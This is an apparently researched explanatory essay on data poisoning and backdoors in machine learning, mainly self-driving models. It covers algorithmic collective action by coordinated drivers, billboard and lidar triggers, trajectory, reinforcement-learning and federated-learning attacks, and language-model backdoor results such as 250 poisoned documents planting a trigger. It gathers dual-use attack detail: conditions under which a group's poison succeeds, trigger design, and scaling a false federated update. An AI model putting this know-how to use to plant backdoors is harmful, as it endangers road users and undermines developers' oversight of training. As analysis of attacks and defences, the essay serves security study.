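
The theory of coordinated data changes grew out of an interest in gig workers. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked whether people whom a platform ranks and scores could influence its software by agreeing to change their own data. The platform trains on a mixture:

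$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary data, $\alpha$ is the fraction of people in the group, and $P^*$ is the distribution of the group's data after its members follow an agreed strategy.

In the main strategy, the group plants a signal by agreeing on a recognisable change $g(x)$ to the input $x$ and a target label $y^*$ that the trained model should output whenever the change is present. If members control both the input and the label, they each submit $(g(x), y^*)$. If they can't change their labels, only those who already have the label $y^*$ add the signal. Hardt and colleagues also analyse a group that wants the model to ignore some feature. Its members leave their inputs unchanged and submit the label that would be most likely if that feature were hidden.

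The group's success $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the model gives the target label to a random new input after the signal has been added to it. For members who control both input and label, Hardt and colleagues prove that

$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta + \epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi.$$

The symbol $\xi$ is an upper limit on how often the signal occurs in ordinary data. $\Delta$ measures how strongly the ordinary data favour some other label where the signal occurs, and is at most 1. $\epsilon$ measures how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier, and ranges from 0, when the model matches that classifier, to just under 0.5.

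For a perfect classifier, the formula compares how much data with the signal comes from the group and how much comes from everybody else. The group supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the dataset, all of it with the signal. Everybody else supplies at most a fraction $(1-\alpha)\xi$ with the signal. If the group's amount is clearly larger, the best classifier follows the group's data on inputs with the signal, however small the group is compared with the whole dataset.

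This gives a group size that is sure to be enough, although a smaller group may also succeed. With $\epsilon = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$, a group that wants a 90% success rate needs at most $\xi/(0.1+\xi)$ of the population. If one in ten ordinary examples carries the signal, this limit is half the population. It falls to about 1% if one in a thousand does, and to about 0.1% if one in ten thousand does.

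Groups that can't change their labels find it harder to influence the model. With a perfect classifier, their guarantee becomes $S(\alpha) > 1 - \frac{(1-p)}{p\,\alpha}\,\xi$, where $p$ is the lowest probability of the target label for any input in the ordinary data. If the target label is very rare for some inputs, $p$ is tiny and the guarantee is useless.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training. They trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills. Members of the simulated group inserted a small dash, which no other résumé contained, at every 20th word and changed the label to the one they wanted. The researchers did more than 2,000 training runs to test this and other strategies. This strategy worked consistently when the group supplied well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than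 125 résumés.

When members changed only the text, they had to do so in about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the label was. The model then included the target label among its predictions, but did not reliably rank it first. This would seriously weaken an attack on a driving model, because a car can carry out only one plan.

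The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered, but longer training helped the group. Scrambling some of the other labels also made the text-only strategy much more effective, because it competed with weaker patterns. Similarly, a group of drivers could have less to overcome at a junction where ordinary drivers already disagree about who goes first than at one where nearly everybody gives way.

### Where driving doesn't fit the theory

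Drivers who contribute data control the label in behaviour cloning. But they can't add a unique dash to the world, so they need a signal that already exists, such as the angle of a junction. They can raise their share of the examples with that signal only by driving through the junction more often than other people do. Nearly everyone else gives way there, so $\Delta$ is probably close to 1.

The theory assumes that each person supplies one example, but a car owner may supply hundreds of related clips or none. It also assumes that the platform trains on everything it receives, whereas Tesla, at least, selects clips in the car and has used people to grade them. Finally, the theory deals with classifiers, which choose a label from a list, so the group either succeeds or fails at each input. The output of a driving model trained on squared error shifts gradually, as in the stop-line example,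 and its errors affect the inputs it receives next.

A rare signal helps the group by keeping $\xi$ small, but a model with few examples of a situation may be far from the best possible classifier there, which means a large $\epsilon$ and a weaker guarantee. The group therefore needs a situation that is rare in everyone else's data but that its members record often enough for the model to learn it properly.

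*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) later relaxed some of these assumptions. It replaces the idealised distributions with a limited number of examples and derives guarantees that a group can calculate before it acts. The model's response to each input in the signal set changes at that input's own threshold, so the group's success rises in steps. In driving, a fault might appear first at the angled junctions with the least ordinary traffic.

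Gauthier and colleagues also find that a group's absolute size matters, not just its relative size. A larger group can pool more data and so choose its strategy better, which implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to a group of the same relative size. But their method assumes that the group knows how many people are in the training set. They call this assumption weak, and it is easy to meet for an opinion poll that publishes its numbers. Tesla owners would need to know how many clips of angled junctions the company had kept, which is much harder to find out.

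Coordination is another difficulty. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes, such as inserting the wrong character. With 0.5% of people taking part, mistakes in both the text and the label could cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group of 0.25% with a 10% error rate did better than a group of 0.5% with a 40% error rate. Mistakes in the text alone lowered the success rate much less.

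In driving data, the label is what the driver does at the junction, and members of the group would often fail to do what they had planned. A member who means to pull out but sees a lorry coming will give way, and the car then records another example of careful driving. The plan works best at empty junctions, where failing to give way may also look less like a fault.

Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups acting on the résumé model at once. Groups that each had nearly 100% success alone could fall to about 25% when both acted, even if they used different characters and wanted different labels. This happened because the model's tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes, treated the two unusual characters as the same. With another pair of characters, the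 second group could even help the first.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the mixture formula to any number of groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others.

The tokenizer problem is more relevant to driving than competition between groups of bad drivers, who seem unlikely to target the same junction. A driving model may also fail to separate situations that look different to people. If it represents an angled junction in much the same way as an ordinary one, every careful driver at an ordinary junction weakens the group's influence. That influence depends on how rare the situation is as the model represents it, which the group can't check.

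### Would millions of clips dilute the attack?

For a common situation, a few hundred bad clips have little effect among the millions that a large fleet records. If a million clips show people stopping at stop lines and 500 show people driving through, the speed predicted by the squared-error model in the earlier example would change by 2.5 millimetres a second.

A small group can supply a much larger share of the examples when a manoeuvre is rare. In a second invented example, a million people contribute 100 clips each, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) belong to a group. Each member performs the manoeuvre wrongly in five clips and drives normally in the other 95. Everyone else supplies a total of 5,000 clips of the manoeuvre. The group's 5,000 bad clips are 0.005% of the 100 million clips in the dataset (the poisoning rate), but 50% of the 10,000 that show the manoeuvre (the local share). At that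 local share, the squared-error model would cross the stop line at 2.5 m/s, and the sampling model would fail to stop half the time.

The general formula for the local share is

$$\ell = \frac{\alpha f_g}{\alpha f_g + (1-\alpha) f_0},$$

where $f_g$ is the fraction of the group's clips that show the manoeuvre, and $f_0$ is the same fraction for everybody else. This assumes that the group always performs it wrongly, that the others always do it properly and that everyone contributes equally many clips. For a group of 0.1% to reach one half, $f_g$ has to be 999 times $f_0$.

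A group of drivers can repeat a particular turn by driving round the block, but they can't keep swerving around a fallen tree. Many dangerous situations are rare because nobody can arrange them, so a group on public roads would be limited to those it can seek out.

Experiments outside driving support the idea that a small amount of poison can affect a small subgroup. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who can add examples but can't see the training data or the model's weights. The attacker uses similar data of its own to find a group of examples that resemble each other. Adding 126 examples caused an error rate of 74% on one subgroup of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while accuracy on the rest stayed close to normal. In a face-recognition dataset, 29 added examples increased the error on one subgroup by 50%.

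These attacks don't require showing the finished model a special pattern, so they resemble the angled-junction plan more than most backdoor experiments do. But the attacker could compute which examples to add, and nobody checked the examples' labels.

Some subgroups are also easier to poison than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that the success of the best attacks depends heavily on the difference in loss (the training error) between a clean model and one that gets the subgroup wrong. Even a rare situation can be hard to poison if the rest of the data imply the right answer. For example, a model that has learned to give way at a hundred kinds of junction may also do so at angled ones.

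*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of driving models trained on a large real-world dataset, finds that a small increase in examples of rare scenarios can significantly improve a model's performance in them. It's reasonable to expect that a small number of bad examples could do corresponding harm, but the study didn't test this.

### Selection can remove the bad clips or multiply them

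A group's share of the recordings from an area can differ from its share of the training data for that area, because the developer decides which recordings to upload, which to keep and how much weight to give them. These decisions could stop the group from changing what the model learns, or make that change much easier to achieve.

The second example had 5,000 bad clips and 5,000 careful ones. If the cars upload a clip only when the driver and the current model disagree, and this keeps 90% of the bad clips but only 9% of the careful ones, the bad share of local clips rises from 50% to 91%. If human graders then reject 95% of the bad clips and accept all the careful ones, 225 bad clips and 450 careful ones remain, so a third are still bad. With the same graders but no upload rule, the bad share would be below 5%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on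 rules that outsiders can't observe.

Weighting during training has a similar effect. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, studied training methods that give extra weight to difficult examples, which developers use to make a model reliable for minorities as well as on average. One such method trains a first model, multiplies the weight of every example that this model got wrong by a factor $\lambda$, and trains again. Ben-Dov and colleagues show that the group then has an effective size of

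$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha\,\frac{\lambda P_{E\mid C} + (1-P_{E\mid C})}{\lambda P_E + (1-P_E)},$$

where $P_E$ is the share of all examples that the first model gets wrong and $P_{E\mid C}$ is that share among the group's examples. If the first model gets 5% of all examples wrong but every one of the group's, and $\lambda$ is 20, a group of 0.1% has the influence of one ten times as large.

This advantage disappears for large groups. Once a group is large enough, the first model learns its pattern and no longer gets it wrong, so the group's data gets no extra weight. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the effect reversed when the group made up about 10% of the data. Concentrating on hard cases therefore benefits small groups rather than large ones, and self-driving developers have good reasons to do it.

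Ben-Dov and colleagues also found a way for a developer to cancel the group's influence. Another of the methods keeps shifting its weight between hard parts of the data, so the developer needs a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. When that set contained none of the group's examples and the developer stopped at the highest accuracy, the group had no success. When the group could get its examples into the validation set, its success rose sharply. With ordinary training, the validation set made almost no difference.

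A driving developer's own carefully written tests could serve as a clean validation set, provided that they include angled junctions.

### The 250-document result

A finding about language models has made the dilution objection look weaker. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models normally get about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

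Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models, including some of the smaller ones on half or twice the usual amount of text. 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

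The pattern held in two other settings. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

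Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation of the language-model result. They solved a very simple model exactly for two kinds of learning. If the network's internal features stay fixed, an attacker who cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the network adapts its features to the data, as modern ones do, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Experiments on small image datasets showed the same gap. The explanation is partial because the trigger still has to get somewhat stronger as the poisoned share of the data falls.

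The figure of 250 is not universal. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a backdoor in a language model that operates software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Runs commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples, and near the threshold success depended on the run's random starting conditions.

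Nobody appears to have trained driving models on larger and larger datasets while keeping the number of poisoned clips fixed, as Souly and colleagues did with text. Their result may not apply to driving. They could write each poisoned document exactly as they wanted, while drivers would produce rough versions of the same manoeuvre in different light and traffic. Their models also produced text rather than continuous steering and speed, and no grader read the documents and removed the strange ones.

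The trigger is probably the biggest difference. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so more clean text adds almost nothing that contradicts the poison. This corresponds to $\xi = 0$ in Hardt and colleagues' formula, where the guarantee no longer depends on the group's share of the data. At an angled junction, by contrast, enlarging the dataset also adds more careful drivers. The number of bad clips needed should therefore grow with the number of careful clips of that junction, even if it doesn't grow with the dataset as a whole. A constant number is more plausible for a trigger that nobody else produces, such as an unusual sequence of movements by several cars.

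It's also unclear how long such a fault would last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A driving fleet's developer keeps training on new recordings, so a group might have to keep supplying poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that usually follows for language models, and they warn that more complex behaviours may need more examples.

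### Conditions for success

No fixed number of drivers would be enough in every case. A group would have a realistic chance if these conditions held together:

- The members have access. Their recordings reach the developer, and the model learns from the part they control. Failing to give way teaches nothing to a model that only steers.
- They are consistent. They make the same deviation in the same recognisable situation, and seldom do the right thing there by accident or for their own safety.
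- The situation is rare for everyone else but easy for the group to seek out. It must also look distinct to the model, or careful driving in similar places will count against the group.
- The bad clips survive selection. The upload rules pick them up, the graders pass them, and later training doesn't give them a lower weight.
- The developer supplies no contrary data. It could outweigh the group with its own demonstrations of the manoeuvre, with simulated practice or with a reward for giving way, as long as it knows that this kind of junction needs them.

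## Can other vehicles or roadside objects plant a hidden trigger?

If a backdoor's trigger is something that almost never occurs in ordinary traffic, such as a particular picture beside the road or an odd sequence of movements by nearby cars, the training data will contain few examples of careful driving to counteract the poisoned ones.

Researchers have planted backdoors like this in several kinds of driving model, often by poisoning only a few percent of the training data. In nearly every experiment, they edited the dataset. The exception is the experiment by Patel and colleagues, in which the attacker changed only the street.

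### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel and colleagues imagined a developer bringing a traffic-light classifier to a new town. The classifier, a network that decides whether a light is red, yellow or green, first learned from 24 lights in one simulated town, where it was 99.57% accurate. In a second town with 37 lights, its accuracy was only 65.51%, so the developer had to retrain it on images from that town. Retraining on clean images raised the accuracy to 98.25%, even though the test images contained billboards.

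During data collection, the attacker's billboards showed a dog for green, a cat for red and a fish for yellow. After the retraining, the attacker swapped the animals so that every colour had a different one. The damage depended on how many lights had billboards during training:

| Lights with billboards in training | Accuracy at those lights after the swap | Accuracy when billboards also stand at other lights |
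|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| All 37 | 33.89% | – |

Three billboards, at 8% of the town's traffic lights, caused the model to misread nearly a quarter of the images. The errors also occurred at lights that had no billboard during training. With billboards at every light, the model was about as accurate as random guessing. It would have been wrong every time if it had relied only on the animals, so the colour of the light must still have influenced its answers.

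The billboards worked because of a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that goes together with the right answer in the training data without having any real connection to it. A version with only red and green lights shows why a model picks this up. Let $y$ be 1 for green and $-1$ for red. The model gets one clue $c$ from the lamp and another clue $b$ from the animal, with $b = 0$ where there is no billboard. It computes $w_c c + w_b b$ and answers "green" if the total is positive. A common way to train such a model is to minimise the average of

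$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w_c c + w_b b)}\right).$$

During data collection, $b = y$ at every billboard, so increasing $w_b$ always reduces this quantity. No training image penalizes the model for relying on the animal. When the attacker swaps the animals, $b$ becomes $-y$, and the model misreads the light if $w_b$ is larger than $w_c$.

Honest labelling doesn't prevent this, and the billboards are a reliable clue only because the labels are right. An annotator who sees a red light and a cat billboard correctly writes "red". No single image contains an error, so a reviewer would have to compare many images to notice that cats always appear with red lights.

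Moving the billboards by a few metres hardly changed the results, and other pictures worked about as well. Retraining only the last layers of the network, about 21% of its parameters, reduced the damage without preventing it. With 18 billboards, accuracy at the affected lights was 74% instead of 62%.

Any passing car would record such a billboard, so the attacker wouldn't need to contribute data. In principle, the method could also work against a company that collects data only with its own vehicles.

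But Patel and colleagues tested the classifier alone, without using its output to drive a simulated car. If a system first cropped the image to the traffic light, the classifier might never receive the part showing the billboard. The retraining data also came from one small town. In a national fleet's dataset, three billboards would supply a tiny share of the images, but no other billboards would provide conflicting examples. It's unclear whether the small share or the lack of conflicting examples would matter more.

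### Objects on other cars

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who contributes lidar recordings and also labels them. The attacker could alter only their own recordings and couldn't see anyone else's, but knew the design of the developer's detection model. In some recordings, the attacker digitally added a common object, such as an exercise ball, to the roofs of cars and deleted the boxes that marked those cars as vehicles. A model trained on these recordings learned to overlook cars that carried the object.

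At a poisoning rate of 14%, the model missed 92% of the cars with the object on the roof, while its detection of ordinary cars fell by 7 percentage points. At 2%, it still missed more than half of the cars with the object. Two other detection models missed 63% and 83% of these cars at the 14% rate.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the model outdoors by driving a car with a lidar on its roof towards another car carrying a cargo bag. The model missed the second car in 96% of 187 recordings. This is good evidence that a real object can activate a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a real object can plant one, because the researchers had planted this one by editing files.

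The attack needs the false labels. If someone drove around with a ball on the roof, the developer's annotators or software would presumably still mark the car, and the model would learn that cars sometimes carry balls. Correct labelling therefore protects much better against this attack than against the billboards.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a version that left the labels of real cars unchanged. They added fake clusters of lidar points that resembled vehicles to the network but not to people, attached the trigger to them and gave them no bounding boxes. When 50 volunteers looked for vehicles in such recordings, they recognised the fakes in only 13.5% of observations. At a poisoning rate of 14%, the model still missed 75% of real cars with the trigger. This version is harder for a reviewer to detect, but it again requires someone who can edit the recordings.

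### One car's movement as the trigger

A trigger made of movement seems closer to what ordinary traffic could produce, because drivers can make the movement without editing any data. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues planted such triggers in trajectory-prediction models. Their attacker shifts the past positions of the vehicle closest to the self-driving car, keeping to a path a real car could drive. The attacker then gives that vehicle a false future path and bends the lanes on the map to match.

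The attacker has to calculate how to bend the lanes. For this, the attacker trains a stand-in for the developer's model and compares two directions in which its weights $\theta$ could change. One is the direction that ordinary training on the altered data would take. The other is the direction that would make the model give the attacker's chosen answer when it meets the trigger. The attacker adjusts the lanes to reduce

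$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}\rVert},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training error and $L_{\text{att}}$ measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal. $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when the two directions are the same. In that case the developer plants the backdoor simply by training the model as usual.

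Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this on nuScenes and Argoverse, two public datasets of recorded traffic. They poisoned 5% of the training data, about 1,600 sequences in nuScenes and 10,300 in Argoverse. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned model's average error in a scene with the trigger exceeded the clean model's by more than 1 metre. City lanes are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has about 1 metre to spare on each side.

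By this measure, 74% to 91% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the victim model and the stand-in. The stand-in always had a different design from the victim, so the attacker didn't need to know which model the developer would train. HiVT, the most accurate model on Argoverse, had an average error of 0.75 metres in ordinary scenes and 3.67 metres in scenes with the trigger.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe the attack as unnoticeable, but it is easier to notice in some models than in others. Poisoning raised the HiVT model's error in ordinary scenes only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres. For another model, MMTransformer, the error roughly doubled, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56. A developer who compared the new model with the previous one would almost certainly notice an increase that large, though they might not suspect an attack.

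The attack also worked well when the attacker could use only a random half of the dataset, with success against HiVT falling from 91% to 86%. However, it became easier to notice, because the share of ordinary scenes in which the poisoned model's error stayed within 0.5 metres of the clean model's fell from 95% to 83%.

Choosing the right scenes to poison could matter more. The attacker normally picked those with the greatest influence on training. When the researchers picked scenes at random instead, the attack's success rate fell only to 86% against HiVT, but from 89% to 71% against a model called LaneGCN. Drivers' choices would be closer to random, since they can't calculate which of their manoeuvres will influence training most.

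The published figures don't reliably show how success changes with more attacking cars or more poisoned data. The success rates for two, three and four attacking cars are identical to those for poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 50%, which is probably a copying error.

These results also come from forecasts made on recorded scenes. No car planned its path from a wrong forecast, so an error of more than 1 metre suggests danger, but the results don't show that it would cause a crash.

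Drivers might be able to plant this kind of backdoor without touching the dataset. A driver can make a small, odd weave and then cut in, and any car that recorded this would correctly pair the weave with the cut-in. A model trained on enough such recordings might predict a cut-in whenever the weave appeared, and the self-driving car might then brake for no reason. This is probably the most natural way for observed road users to plant a trigger, but Pourkeshavarz and colleagues didn't test it. The drivers would have to do it without bent lanes or the calculation. To match the poisoning rate on Argoverse, they would also need to get about 10,300 sufficiently similar sequences into the dataset.

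### Several cars as the trigger

Chen and colleagues attacked the driving decision itself. They trained policies with offline reinforcement learning in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the policy controls the steering and throttle. The simulator gives the policy 259 numbers describing the car's motion, its route and the distances to surrounding vehicles, rather than camera images.

The trigger was a coordinated manoeuvre by two other cars, and the attacker wanted the policy to respond with a sudden left turn. The poisoned recordings made up 10% of the dataset. The table gives the share of runs in which the car failed to reach its destination, out of 100 runs for each figure:

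| Policy and trigger | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean policy, no trigger | 0% | 23% | 18% |
| Two cars pass at the same time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One car passes while another overtakes | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One car brakes while another overtakes | 90% | 73% | 56% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned policies never failed on the easy map. On the medium and hard maps they failed in 15% to 34% of runs, close to the clean policy's failure rate. The most complicated trigger was the hardest to teach. The attack also succeeded less often when Chen and colleagues used more attacking cars at the same poisoning rate. They attribute this to the greater variety of movements that the policy then has to recognise.

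These results depend on the attacker rewriting actions and rewards, which nobody can do by driving past. MetaDrive normally rewards progress along the road and subtracts 5 points for hitting another vehicle or 10 for leaving the road. The attacker instead set the reward for the poisoned actions to half the maximum final reward.

Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so a contributor would have less to falsify. If the contributor really did swerve whenever two other cars passed, the recorded action would be wrong without any editing. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, but they did test behaviour cloning with edited actions. The trigger raised the failure rate from 33% to 90% on the easy map and from 45% to 71% on the medium map. It had no harmful effect on the hard map, where 31% of runs failed with the trigger and 35% without it. However, a variant trained only on recordings with low safety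 costs failed in 71% of runs with the trigger on the hard map, so the earlier result isn't good evidence that behaviour cloning is immune.

The attacker also had to train the policy not to react to manoeuvres that only resembled the trigger. A policy poisoned with two cars passing together tended to swerve when only one car passed. Without correction, such manoeuvres caused failures in 78% to 100% of runs. Chen and colleagues reduced this to at most 13% by adding as many recordings of these manoeuvres as poisoned recordings, with the correct actions left in place. The attacker therefore supplied about twice as much data as the 10% rate suggests. A loosely organised group of drivers who left out these extra recordings would probably plant a fault that appeared too often to stay hidden.

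Chen and colleagues also failed to limit the backdoor to cars passing at one particular speed. It reacted across a wide range of speeds, which makes the trigger easier for real drivers to perform and harder for an attacker to keep secret.

Even a precise trigger can occur by chance. Chen and colleagues searched recordings of US traffic and found two cars passing together in 0.13% of passing events. A single car would rarely encounter this, but if other vehicles passed a fleet's cars a million times a day, the pattern would appear about 1,300 times a day without an attacker. A simpler trigger, one car passing, worked in every run, but ordinary traffic would set it off constantly.

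### A backdoor that hardly affects the score

Kalra and colleagues used behaviour cloning in a car-racing game to show that an attacker can gain nearly complete control over a driving policy while its score stays almost normal. The policy took small images as input and chose between accelerating, braking, steering left, steering right and doing nothing. It learned from demonstrations by a trained program, not by people. The researchers pasted a red square of three by three pixels into 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset.

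The poisoned policy chose to accelerate in 96% of the images that contained the square, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. When the square was absent, the poisoned policy scored an average of 839 points and the clean one 841, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have found nothing wrong. Scores dropped sharply only when the attacker had altered more than 70% to 80% of the acceleration images.

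A square of random noise was harder to spot, but it was also harder for the policy to learn. At the same poisoning rate, it made the policy accelerate 80% of the time, and near-complete control required poisoning about 20% to 25% of the acceleration images. An attacker who can't use a bright, uniform pattern may therefore need several times as much poisoned data.

Making a car accelerate doesn't necessarily make it crash. When the researchers showed the red square at 100 random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When they instead chose 100 moments at which the policy would almost certainly have done something other than accelerate, as in a sharp bend, the average score fell to about −4,700. A single wrong action at such a moment can cause errors to compound.

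This attack used access that someone at the roadside doesn't have. The attacker had to read the policy's output while it was driving to choose those moments, and pasted the square directly into the camera image in both training and the test.

Even so, the experiment is relevant to contributors because nobody had to drive wrongly. An object that was regularly in view when people accelerated could in principle become associated with accelerating, just as the animals became associated with the traffic lights. A real object would be a less convenient trigger because its size, position and lighting would keep changing, whereas the red square was always the same nine pixels in the same corner.

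### When the attacker also trains the model

The attacker in *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) has even more access. They take a working model, retrain it on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, and give it to the user. This goes well beyond data poisoning, but an ordinary driver could perform the trigger.

The simulation put a self-driving car into traffic on a circular road 230 metres long. Human drivers on such a road tend to produce stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly slow down and speed up for no obvious reason. The self-driving car used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to smooth out these waves.

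Wang and colleagues used a combination of two cars' speeds and the distance between them as the trigger. The self-driving car was travelling at about 4 metres per second, and the car in front, a little over 2 metres ahead, was going about half as fast. The original controller braked in this situation, but the poisoned one accelerated into the car in front, whose driver could then make an insurance claim.

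The researchers used 800 samples to model the trigger and 80,000 ordinary ones, so the trigger samples were about 1% of the total. The attack caused a crash in all 20 simulated runs. Without the trigger, the poisoned controller earned an average reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the original. With a different trigger, the car braked and accelerated in a way that brought back the stop-and-go waves.

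Wang and colleagues picked trigger values close to ordinary traffic data, and two methods for detecting poisoned examples failed to find them. They also derived how many samples are enough to describe the trigger, and showed that this number doesn't depend on how complex the traffic system is. This result concerns how well the attacker can describe the trigger, not how many examples a network needs to learn it, so it isn't the same as the finding that language models need a roughly constant number of poisoned documents.

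A driver could easily set off this backdoor by slowing down in front of the victim. Planting it through behaviour cloning would be harder, because contributors would have to accelerate repeatedly towards a slower car a couple of metres ahead.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a part of the system that makes no driving decisions. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues attacked networks that clean up camera images before other software uses them. In their example, a network that removes raindrops also turns a red traffic light green in the image. The attacker could be an insider, an intruder or someone who publishes a poisoned model for developers to fine-tune.

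Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have attacked these models by using a physical object, such as a balloon, to trigger dangerous instructions to the rest of the driving system. Anyone could put a balloon beside a road, but it works as a trigger only if the attacker has already linked it to the dangerous instruction in the training data.

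### From edited data to ordinary driving

The poisoning rates in these experiments are not directly comparable, because a poisoned example ranges from a genuine photograph of a billboard to a recording with a made-up reward.

| Experiment | What the attacker could change | Poisoning rate | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Billboards in the street | 3 to 37 of 37 traffic lights | Traffic-light classifier in a simulated town | Accuracy fell from 98.25% to between 77% and 33.89% |
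| Zhang and colleagues | Their own lidar recordings and labels | 2% to 14% | Object detection on a public dataset, then with a real car | Missed from over half to 92% of marked cars, and 96% outdoors |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Recorded paths and maps | 5% | Trajectory prediction on two public datasets | 74% to 91% of attacks added over 1 metre of error |
| Chen and colleagues | Recorded movements, actions and rewards | 10%, plus as many near misses | Offline reinforcement learning in a simulator | 56% to 100% of runs failed |
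| Kalra and colleagues | Images, but not actions | 2.31% | Behaviour cloning in a racing game | Accelerated in 96% of images with the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | The training data and the model itself | About 1% | Congestion controller on a simulated circular road | Crashed in 20 of 20 runs |

None of these experiments tested a production-scale model poisoned only by real people's driving. The billboard attack did not edit the dataset, but it used objects instead of driving and a small classifier instead of a driving model. The experiments with movement triggers used manoeuvres that people could perform, but the researchers edited the data to change what happened afterwards.

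Researchers could test much of this without a real fleet. They could ask volunteers in driving simulators to perform an agreed manoeuvre, then add the unedited recordings to a large set of ordinary driving data. Training several models with different numbers of these recordings would show whether people's rough, varied attempts can work in place of the exact patterns that researchers have planted so far. Running the recordings through a realistic selection process first would show how many a developer would be likely to keep.

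## What changes when the cars train the model themselves?

A developer that collects recordings can check them. Tesla's graders, for instance, could reject a clip of a driver failing to give way. With federated learning, the developer can't do this, because each car trains the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting changes in the model's weights to a server. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* mentions several reasons to train this way, including the cost of storing recordings, the bandwidth needed to upload them and privacy law.

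### One round of training

The server starts a round by sending the current model, with weights $\theta_t$, to a group of cars $S_t$. Each car $i$ trains the model on its own $n_i$ examples and ends up with slightly different weights $\theta_i$. It sends back the difference, $u_i = \theta_i - \theta_t$, which is its update. The server then averages the updates, usually giving more weight to cars with more data:

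$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{i\in S_t}\frac{n_i}{\sum_{j\in S_t} n_j}\,u_i$$

The new model goes out to another group of cars, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

An update for a network with a million weights is a list of a million small numbers. The server can test how the update changes the model's output, but it can't look up which junction or driver the update came from. An odd update could come from a snowstorm, a dirty camera or an attacker.

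The drivers at the angled junction wouldn't have to tamper with anything, because their cars' software would train on their bad driving and send a correctly computed update. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* labelled each image in its experiment with the path the car went on to take, so no person had to annotate or grade it. A fleet that worked this way would lose the human check that might have removed the group's clips, and the cars would train on them unless their own software filtered them out first.

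An attacker who controls a car's software has much more power than one who can only tamper with its training data, because a false update can reproduce the effect of any poisoned dataset. If the developer simply averages the cars' updates, the attacker can also make the false update large enough to offset the size of the fleet. For example, if 1,000 cars count equally and the attacker wants to move one weight by 0.01, a single car can do it by reporting a change of 10. A large fleet therefore doesn't protect the model by itself, and the developer has to limit how much one car can contribute.

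### Who trains this way in 2026

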